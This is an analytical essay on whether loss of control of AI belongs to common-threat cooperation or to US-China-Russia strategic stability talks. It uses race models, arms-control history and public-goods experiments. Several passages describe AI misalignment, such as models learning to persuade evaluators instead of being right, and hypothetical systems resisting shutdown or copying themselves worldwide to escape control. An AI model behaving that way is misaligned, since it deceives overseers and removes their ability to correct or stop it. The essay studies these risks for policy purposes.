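# Is losing control of AI a shared global hazard or a matter for strategic stability talks?

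## The danger and the two kinds of talks

Loss of control of AI means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some governments and researchers fear that this could happen with advanced AI, and some of the researchers think it could end in human extinction. The harm might reach every country, so prevention falls partly to diplomats, who can draw on two different traditions. In stability talks, rival states discuss the military threats they pose to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear missiles. In common-threat cooperation, states work together against a danger that threatens them all, rivals or not, such as a pandemic or an asteroid. The choice matters because missile talks and disease control involve different people, require them to disclose different information and give them different reasons to keep their word.

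### Misalignment and loss of control

The fear of losing control centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count depends on the context. For diplomacy, it is enough to use the narrower sense, in which a misaligned system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

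This can happen without anyone being careless. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour, so they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Sometimes the goal they set poorly represents the one they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more often correct. In other cases a model learns the wrong lesson from sound examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

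Bengio and colleagues list three things that would have to come together for loss of control: abilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system enough access to do harm. They define the phrase more narrowly than everyday usage does, applying it only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment is the route that worries researchers most, but a person could also build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less control over machines.

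Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find such scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve preparation now. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the abilities needed, but at levels too low for loss of control. Such judgements go out of date quickly, since the group also reported that the length of task AI agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

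Loss of control is distinct from two related dangers. The first is malicious use, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm and the system does what its user wants. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was referring to misuse when he spoke in May 2026 of a US-Chinese protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as recounted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

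The other subject is AI inside weapons. In November 2026, Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Each government decides what software goes into its own weapons. The two subjects overlap, since a misaligned system with access to nuclear command would be far more dangerous than one without it. But even if a government kept AI out of its nuclear weapons entirely, a company in its country could still lose control of a model.

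### Stability talks

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. If two nuclear powers could each destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each would have reason in a crisis to fire before losing its own, and each would know that the other had the same reason. A false alarm or a misread military exercise might then start a war that neither side wanted. If both forces could survive an attack and retaliate, neither side would need to rush to fire.

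According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), arms control theorists, above all Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, concluded that rivals should limit defences as well as the weapons best suited to destroying the other side's nuclear forces. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a country that has already lost most of its missiles, which would make striking first more tempting. Arbatov's *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (2023) dates the term to the late 1980s, when it replaced the vaguer "equality and equal security" of the 1970s negotiations. In June 1990 the American and Soviet governments used it in a joint statement (*Soviet-United States Joint Statement*, George H.W. Bush Library, 1990), which tied stability to forces that could survive attack, to removing incentives for a first strike, and to transparency and predictability. *Negotiating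 Primacy* treats the received view that stability guided American policy as open to doubt. The rival reading, as the title suggests, is that Washington was bargaining for advantage, and a state could do the same in talks about AI.

The 2021 talks between the United States and Russia show who normally attends strategic stability talks. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue that June to make the nuclear relationship more predictable and lower the risk of war, according to The White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021). CGTN (2021), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the first session took place behind closed doors in Geneva in July. Wendy Sherman, the US Deputy Secretary of State, met Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, listed the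 rest of the US team as officials from the National Security Council and the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Sending government officials is sensible when the subject is missiles, which governments own, but the format has no obvious place for a private company.

Bugos (2021) reported in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* that a second session in September produced a joint statement and two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and one on "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects". Such results are typical, and treaties come only after years of meetings, if they come at all. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, thought the agenda could be broad, though, and include emerging technologies and military practices that might complicate a crisis, so AI would fit as a topic.

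Little of this was operating in 2026. Washington broke off the dialogue with Moscow after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral cap for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor, but President Donald Trump declined. His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called instead for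 a new era of arms control that would include China. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way with Russia or China by December.

The one sign of movement came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. But the three set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. The next day Ryabkov saw no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue, either with Washington alone or among the three, but said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, according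 to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had argued on the eve of the summit that progress needs sustained contact among diplomatic, political and military experts. A standing forum of the five recognised nuclear powers has met since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

The stability agenda to which loss of control would be added is therefore rather thin. Rivals also tend to stop talking when relations turn bad, as Moscow and Washington did over Ukraine and Beijing and Washington did over Taiwan, so the talks could be suspended when an AI system escapes human control.

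### Common-threat cooperation

When states cooperate against a shared danger such as a virus or an asteroid, they have much to fear from the danger and little from each other, at least on that issue. In principle every state belongs, because an outbreak can begin anywhere and an asteroid can strike anywhere. The work is done mostly by health officials and astronomers, who meet through bodies such as the World Health Organization and the International Asteroid Warning Network.

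Parties to talks on a shared hazard disclose facts about it, such as a genetic sequence, a count of cases or an orbit. They often rely on incident notification, an agreed duty or channel for telling other states about a dangerous event. How much they lose by disclosing these facts varies a lot. An astronomer who publishes an orbit gives away almost nothing, but if a government reports an outbreak, other countries may close their borders to its people and goods.

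The incentives differ too. Safety from a pandemic or an asteroid is a global public good, a benefit that no state can be excluded from and that one state's use does not reduce. The usual temptation is to let somebody else pay for it. How badly that hurts depends on the kind of good:

- A weakest-link good depends on the state that does least. Disease eradication is the standard case, since a virus that survives in one country can spread again to all the others. Rich states have a selfish reason to help poor ones.
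- A single-best-effort good needs only one capable actor. If one space agency deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe, including the states that contributed nothing.

AI safety seems to depend on both the worst laboratory and the best one. If a single careless developer could lose control of a system that then harmed the whole world, safety would depend on the worst laboratory. If one laboratory found a dependable way to align models and published it, the whole world could benefit from that one effort, but the other laboratories would still have to adopt the method, so safety would again depend on the worst of them.

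Enemies as well as friends have cooperated against shared dangers. In 1964 the world's nuclear arsenals held some 36,000 weapons, most of them American, with the Soviet Union closing the gap. From the middle of that decade the two governments, often in collaboration, built the system that restrains the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, as the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* recounts. The system's central treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, now has more than 190 parties, and nine states have nuclear weapons. The cooperation lasted for decades but was not immune to rivalry. The Belfer Center task force found that US-Russian cooperation on nuclear issues had almost completely stopped.

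### An asteroid, a missile and a misaligned AI

Harm from a misaligned AI would fall between an asteroid strike, which nobody causes, and a missile strike, which someone orders. A company would build the AI on purpose, but nobody, including the company, would want the harm.

| | Asteroid | Nuclear missile | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nobody makes it | A government builds and owns it | Most likely a company in one country builds it |
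| Who wants the harm | Nobody | The government that fires it | Nobody |
| Who could suffer | Whoever lives where it strikes | The target, and the attacker if the target can retaliate | Potentially everyone, starting perhaps with the builder's own country |
| What other states need to know | Its path | Numbers, types and readiness of weapons | How the system behaves, and perhaps how its developers trained it |

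The second and third rows support treating loss of control as a common threat. Nobody gains from a system that nobody controls, so Washington would welcome a warning from Beijing about an escaped model as much as a warning about a comet. The other two rows weaken the case, because the hazard is a by-product of a technology that the builder's government values for money and military power and does not want to give up.

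Rivalry may help cause the hazard. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that disagree about how the race adds to the danger. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, which could cause catastrophic accidents. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and thinks a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Karl Mueller adds that leaders might attack a rival's AI programme because they believe it is close to a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong. If Brundage or Mueller is right, the hazard differs from an asteroid strike because it comes partly from a security contest of the kind that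 stability talks exist to calm.

Yet the usual tools of those talks are poorly suited to AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the same collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring one means prying into secrets about the other. Safety-capability entanglement adds to the difficulty, because research that makes AI safer may also make it more powerful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves safety, but it also makes the model a better product and perhaps a better weapon. Governments may hesitate to give such a technique to a competitor, even if they sincerely want the competitor's systems to be safe.

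Both framings can therefore be partly right. An accidental loss of control would be a shared threat, but the race that makes it more likely and the secrecy around it are part of the rivalry between states. Which framing fits better may also change with events, since a government that discovered a runaway system on its own territory would have strong reasons both to warn the world and to keep quiet.

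Three questions help to weigh the evidence, whether it comes from theory, experiments, past cooperation, AI incidents or recent diplomacy.

Talks between two countries might be enough if those two hold nearly all frontier AI. Open-weight models weaken the case for bilateral talks, because anyone can download their parameters and run them, and developers cannot take them back once they are public.

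If states can give a useful warning without exposing how a model works, they could adopt practices from disease control and asteroid tracking. If they cannot, they will probably want small, confidential talks.

If a government feels safer whenever its rival's AI is safer, it mainly needs a reliable way to share what it knows. But if it would rather press ahead while its rival holds back, it needs proof that the rival is holding back too, which is the older and harder problem of arms control.

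## Theory: when a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate

Some governments would rather press ahead with AI while a rival holds back. Others would hold back too if they could be sure the rival would. A government's preference depends on what it expects to gain by racing and how much it thinks racing adds to the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, offers a way to analyze both factors.

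In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. The name comes from a story about two captured criminals who betray each other and both suffer for it. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. In the usual example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner settles for the hare. Some writers therefore call this game a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma.

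In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise means little unless each side can check that the other is keeping it and punish a breach. Arms control treaties try to make this possible. In an assurance game, good information about the danger and the other side's intentions may be enough for cooperation, which is closer to how states deal with epidemics.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards powerful AI or to take care. The numbers here are illustrative. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 100; otherwise the two states split it. If humans lose control of the AI, each state loses L, whoever built the system. The chance of losing control is 0.01 if neither state races, 0.07 if one does and 0.10 if both do.

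If a state's rival takes care, the state can expect 50 − 0.01L from taking care and 100 − 0.07L from racing. Racing is the better reply when the extra half of the prize outweighs the extra expected loss, that is, when 50 > 0.06L, or L is below about 833. If the rival races, the state can expect −0.07L from taking care and 50 − 0.10L from racing, so racing is the better reply when 50 > 0.03L, or L is below about 1,667.

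Each figure below is what one state can expect, given its own choice and its rival's.

| Loss L if control fails | Both take care | It races alone | It alone takes care | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 65 | −35 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | −70 | −50 | Assurance game |
| 2,000 | 30 | −40 | −140 | −150 | Care is best whatever the rival does |
| 1,000, but a lone racer adds little risk (0.01, 0.04, 0.10) | 40 | 60 | −40 | −50 | Chicken |

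With L at 500, each state would lose five times the whole prize if control were lost. Each still does better by racing than by taking care, whether its rival is careful (65 against 45) or racing (0 against −35). Both therefore race and end up with 0, although each would have had 45 if both had taken care. They race despite the size of the possible loss because each weighs only the risk that its own choice adds.

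With L at 1,000, each state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival takes care or races. Taking care is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so two states that trust each other that much will both hold back. Two governments that both want restraint could still end up racing just because they doubt each other.

When L is 2,000, each state takes care even if the other does not. The states need an accurate view of the danger, but not a treaty.

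The last row keeps L at 1,000 but changes the odds so that the second racer adds most of the risk. The result is a game of chicken, in which each state would prefer to race alone but would hold back if it were certain that the other would race. A state gains the advantage by committing first and visibly, for instance by spending heavily on data centres. Talks would then have to settle who holds back and what that state gets in return.

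Some people see the AI race this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a comfortable lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. In terms of the example, his view is that a lone leader adds little risk and a close race adds a lot. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the plan assumes China would allow this lead without going to war and Washington would use it for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

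All four rows describe the same technology. A state moves from one row to another when its beliefs about L or its own skill change. Suppose that L is 1,000 and that one government thinks its engineers are good enough to race alone at a risk of 0.04 instead of 0.07. It expects a payoff of 60 from racing and 40 from care, so it races. Its rival accepts the original odds and would have preferred mutual care, but its best reply to a racer is to race, so one government's overconfidence is enough to make both race in an assurance game.

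Better safety techniques can have the same effect. If L stays at 1,000 and researchers find a method that halves every risk, the payoffs become those of the first row, and an assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that were holding back, at a risk of 1 per cent, now have a reason to race, at a risk of 5 per cent. If they were already racing, the method simply cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 5. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar paradox in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a formal model of races for risky technologies. According to the summary in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), investment in safety can raise the risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. States that share safety research, the most natural form of cooperation against a common AI threat, may therefore also need some agreement on restraint.

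### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would hit every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus the level of enmity between teams if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

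If the teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A lead of 0.3 with enmity at 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that extra teams and extra enmity can both make disaster more likely, especially when risk-taking counts for more than skill. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

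That last result is awkward for diplomats, because both traditions of talks value transparency, but a later model qualifies it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance while racing to build a dangerous military technology, and compares cases in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level have reason to compete harder.

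Both results concern information about who is ahead. Neither model gives a reason to hide facts about the hazard itself, such as a report that a system resisted shutdown, although such a report might also reveal how capable the system is. As a rough rule, it is safer for a government to tell a rival about accidents and failures than about its progress.

Other models concern the state that is behind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that trails a moderately hostile rival, or that has little capability of its own, deploys the dangerous technology only after catching up. If the rivalry is intense, it can't be relied on to wait. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might persuade it to wait, in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing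 because each side loses something by breaking it, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Such a bargain suits a game of chicken because it compensates one side for giving way.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the debate among theorists is over which row of the table describes the United States and China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and put survival first. On those premises, they argue, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely and threatens liberal democracy at home, so a state that puts survival first should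 prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one it might win. They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma and that cooperation to control it is strategically sound. That conclusion depends on leaders accepting how large the risks are. An official who thinks American engineers can handle the control problem can accept both premises and still want to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing three payoffs. They begin with the racers' own view, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Only the order of the numbers matters, and this order is a prisoner's dilemma. They first lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and raises the risks of catastrophe, including nuclear war. The game is still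 a prisoner's dilemma, since racing remains the better choice whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Next they lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal or copy models or sabotage the leader, so a lead in AI may not bring domination. Finally, they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation reduces the risks further, which makes it an assurance game.

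Fear of a mutual race does not change the game by itself. To argue that the game does change, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on doubts about the prize and confidence in what cooperation can achieve, and both are open to dispute. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that starting a race makes the rival more likely to join.

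The prize may well be smaller than racers think. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI do not last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, though these figures are now old. If the prize in the worked example is halved to 50 and L stays at 500, mutual care is worth 20 and racing alone only 15, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game without any change in the danger. But if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a small lead could grow instead of fading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a rapid feedback loop would also raise the risk of losing control, and nobody would hold the advantage if that happened.

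A personal blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), makes the opposing case. Overfishing and climate change also begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but as the visible damage grows, the gain from defecting shrinks and cooperation becomes more attractive. AI capability does not run out with use, the race may have only one round, and a rival cannot easily see another country's alignment failures. The dilemma would therefore persist until racers came to believe that racing would make them lose control of what they build. The post is only a sketch, but its point about visibility seems right. It matters for incident notification because a failure that other governments hear about is AI's closest equivalent to a visible decline in fish stocks.

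Work published by RAND, an American research organisation, does not settle whether the United States and China would race or cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, December 2025) models the choice the two countries face. According to RAND's newsletter summary of the study, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a prisoner's dilemma could arise if each country hurries for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. If both decide instead that the risks of haste outweigh the benefit of being first, they could cooperate to manage those risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a series of games and also finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

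Rivals may need inspections even in an assurance game. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep an existing agreement. They set the value of the agreement at 1. A state that secretly cheats starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the cheater wins with probability w. Winning is worth U, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement holds if U × (1 − p) × w is less than 1. With U at 1.5 and p at 0.1, it holds as long as w is below about 0.74. With U at 2 and the same p, the limit falls to about 0.56.

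Quick detection keeps w close to one half, because the other side can respond before the cheater has built a lead. Aarne and Petrie propose detecting cheating quickly with AI chips that can prove how their owners use them. They admit that their formula treats losing the race as equal to catastrophe, although most governments would rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone, so the formula understates the temptation to cheat.

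### What kind of public good is AI safety?

Two-player games leave out most countries, but cooperation against a common threat is supposed to include them. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced Barrett's scheme and applied it to superintelligence. The last column of the table below adds the parts of AI safety that seem to fit each category.

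| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Hard to enforce? | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort | Asteroid defence | Not normally | Discovering a reliable control method |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Disease eradication | Usually | Basic safeguards wherever developers work |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes | Developing shared safety tests |
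| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Not racing, and not seizing the benefits |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | A common format for incident reports |

AI Impacts classed the technical side of controlling superintelligence as a "single best effort" problem, one that a single successful attempt would solve for everyone. Without a race, somebody probably would solve it, because a capable government would have its own reasons to do so. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and 14 co-authors from Western and Chinese institutions, takes a similar view of technical breakthroughs. It also describes great powers as a possible "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a good whether or not others help. Companies,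 however, tend to provide too little safety because they pay for the measures themselves and cannot capture most of the benefit.

The weakest-link description makes AI look most like a pandemic, but it fits only part of the problem. A country that fails to eradicate a disease usually lacks money or health workers, which richer countries can supply. A leading AI company that cuts corners has plenty of money and some of the best engineers in the world, but it lacks a reason to slow down. The missing public good at the frontier is therefore mostly mutual restraint. Barrett's examples of that type include the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and bans on nuclear tests. Rivals have handled these problems through arms control and taboo.

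Weakest-link thinking fits better away from the frontier of AI development. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Open-weight models add to the problem by making capable systems available in countries that have no safety regulator. Helping those countries set up a regulator would be much like public health assistance.

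Rendall and colleagues point out that a single actor can also help everyone. A state that solved alignment would have a reason to share the solution, because a rival's loss of control would harm it too, and others would have a reason to adopt it. However, the worked example suggests that a technique that makes racing safer can also make it more attractive. Safety and capabilities are also entangled, so a technique meant to make AI safer may make it more capable as well.

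Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their own framing. If AI safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. Developing countries may see safety rules as a brake on their growth, as some saw limits on emissions. A company that expects to have to share its safety research may do less of it. A state may also hold back on safety because it fears that competitors will spend the same money on offensive AI, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma. They think a national security framing can attract more money and attention, but that it narrows the risks governments consider and makes international work harder.

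Under the public good framing, who should take part therefore depends on the task. Writing common standards and spreading basic safeguards require nearly every country. Restraint at the frontier of AI development requires the few countries working there and their companies. Barrett's scheme does not include companies.

### The argument for deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, start from the fear of losing control of AI and reach a position much closer to nuclear strategy. They argue that a rival's rush to superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. If it does, it may dominate everyone else, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger. A government therefore has a reason to stop the project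 even if it doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical strikes on data centres. If every government knows that others would do this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

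The shared danger here becomes a reason for coercion, which is possible because data centres, unlike asteroids, have owners who can be threatened. This argument does not require rivals to trust each other or care about the common good, so it could work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where the case for common-threat cooperation is weakest. In the first row of the worked example, a state that races alone gains 20 compared with mutual care. Suppose that sabotage stops half of all such attempts and returns both states to mutual care. To be deterred, the racer must then lose more than 20 from each failed attempt, through wrecked equipment or punishment. Stability talks under such a regime could start with which projects would provoke an attack and how a state could show that its own were harmless.

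History gives the position some support. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors at RAND argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. They doubt that a multilateral agreement on AI will come before the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. If they are right, cooperation against the common danger depends on first establishing stability between the rivals.

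Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence would only buy time, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres that a rival can find and hit. They add that it works only if every important leader believes in it, and there may always be one who does not. If companies learn to defend their systems against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left, and a government might fire at a data centre wrongly believing it held a secret project. Still, they do not reject deterrence, because a race would also risk nuclear escalation and they cannot say which risk is higher. A pause enforced by deterrence might also give researchers time to make AI safer.

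Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would carry out the threat. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop research that looks harmless. Leaders without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would change if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Disbelief also makes cooperation harder, because leaders who think the danger is fictional have no reason to sign an agreement.

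Deterrence by sabotage would also discourage the warnings that incident notification depends on, because a government that admitted it had nearly lost control of a model would be giving its rival a reason to attack. Sabotage is useful only before control fails. If a system had already copied itself to computers around the world, bombing the data centre that trained it would achieve little, and the rivals would need each other's help to find the copies. The logic of strategic stability therefore applies mainly before control is lost, after which the rivals mainly face a common threat.

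Some analysts want stability without sabotage or a slowdown. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on surviving the transition by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes.

### If researchers solved the control problem

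Suppose researchers found a dependable way to keep any AI system under human control, and everyone adopted it. In the worked example, all three probabilities would fall to zero and L would no longer affect the payoffs. Racing would then beat care by 100 to 50 if the rival holds back and by 50 to 0 if the rival races, so states that had held back out of fear would lose their reason to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and technical alignment removes only one of them, takeover by a misaligned system. A government or small group could still use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else, and a rival that expected this could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption might break down societies before they can adapt, and competition might push people to hand more and more decisions to obedient machines. Success on control could make some of these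 risks worse, since an AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to a conqueror.

While superintelligence is dangerous to its owner, the leader has a reason to be careful, but once it is safe to use, the leader can exploit its advantage without hesitation. A lagging government may foresee this, so it could want the control problem solved and still worry about when the solution arrives and who has it first. The balance of power therefore matters in any negotiation about loss of control, even if all the parties sincerely fear the same accident. Theorists mostly suggest bargains over gains. Stafford and Trager have the leader share other technology, and Aarne and Petrie let a lagging state offer concessions that make an agreement worthwhile for the leader. AI Impacts wanted a treaty among the countries able to build superintelligence that would cover the fair division of its benefits as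 well as safety measures. It assumed that governments, not companies, would be running the projects by then.

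## Experiments, surveys and crisis exercises

Game theory predicts what governments would do if they weighed their payoffs consistently, and researchers can partly test whether people weigh payoffs that way. Economists and psychologists have paid volunteers to play games in which a group must spend money to avert a shared loss. Pollsters have asked the public about the dangers of AI, and RAND has put American officials and analysts through imagined AI crises. All three groups are imperfect stand-ins for a government, though for different reasons.

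### Paying together to avert a loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that many later researchers adapted. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds each. Every student started with €40 and in each round could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90 per cent in ten of the groups, 50 per cent in ten others and 10 per cent in the rest. Five groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

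A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The groups at 10 per cent therefore had good reason not to pay, but half of the groups at 90 per cent failed even though paying was in their interest. Leaders who think AI is unlikely to escape human control may behave like the low-risk groups. However, the students risked only their savings, and a government that feared extinction would have much more at stake at the same odds.

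Milinski's groups knew that €120 would be enough, but nobody knows how much caution would be enough to keep advanced AI under control. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when a group doesn't know how much is enough. AI Impacts has applied Scott Barrett's classification of public goods to superintelligence. The experimenters did not tell the students that climate change had inspired the game, so the results are relevant to any danger with a threshold.

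The experiment involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group: ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every player in the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

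When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten bought enough. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than they had pledged. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg hid the threshold from another ten groups, telling them only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. These groups bought 77 chips on average, about half as many as the informed groups, and all suffered the loss. Ten groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did no better.

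### Why an unknown threshold wrecks cooperation

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine students have each bought 15. The tenth can complete the total by also buying 15, which costs €6 and saves €15. If the other nine have bought none, 15 chips would save no one's money, and the tenth does better to buy none. This is an assurance game, and because the students can talk before they choose, most groups reach the threshold.

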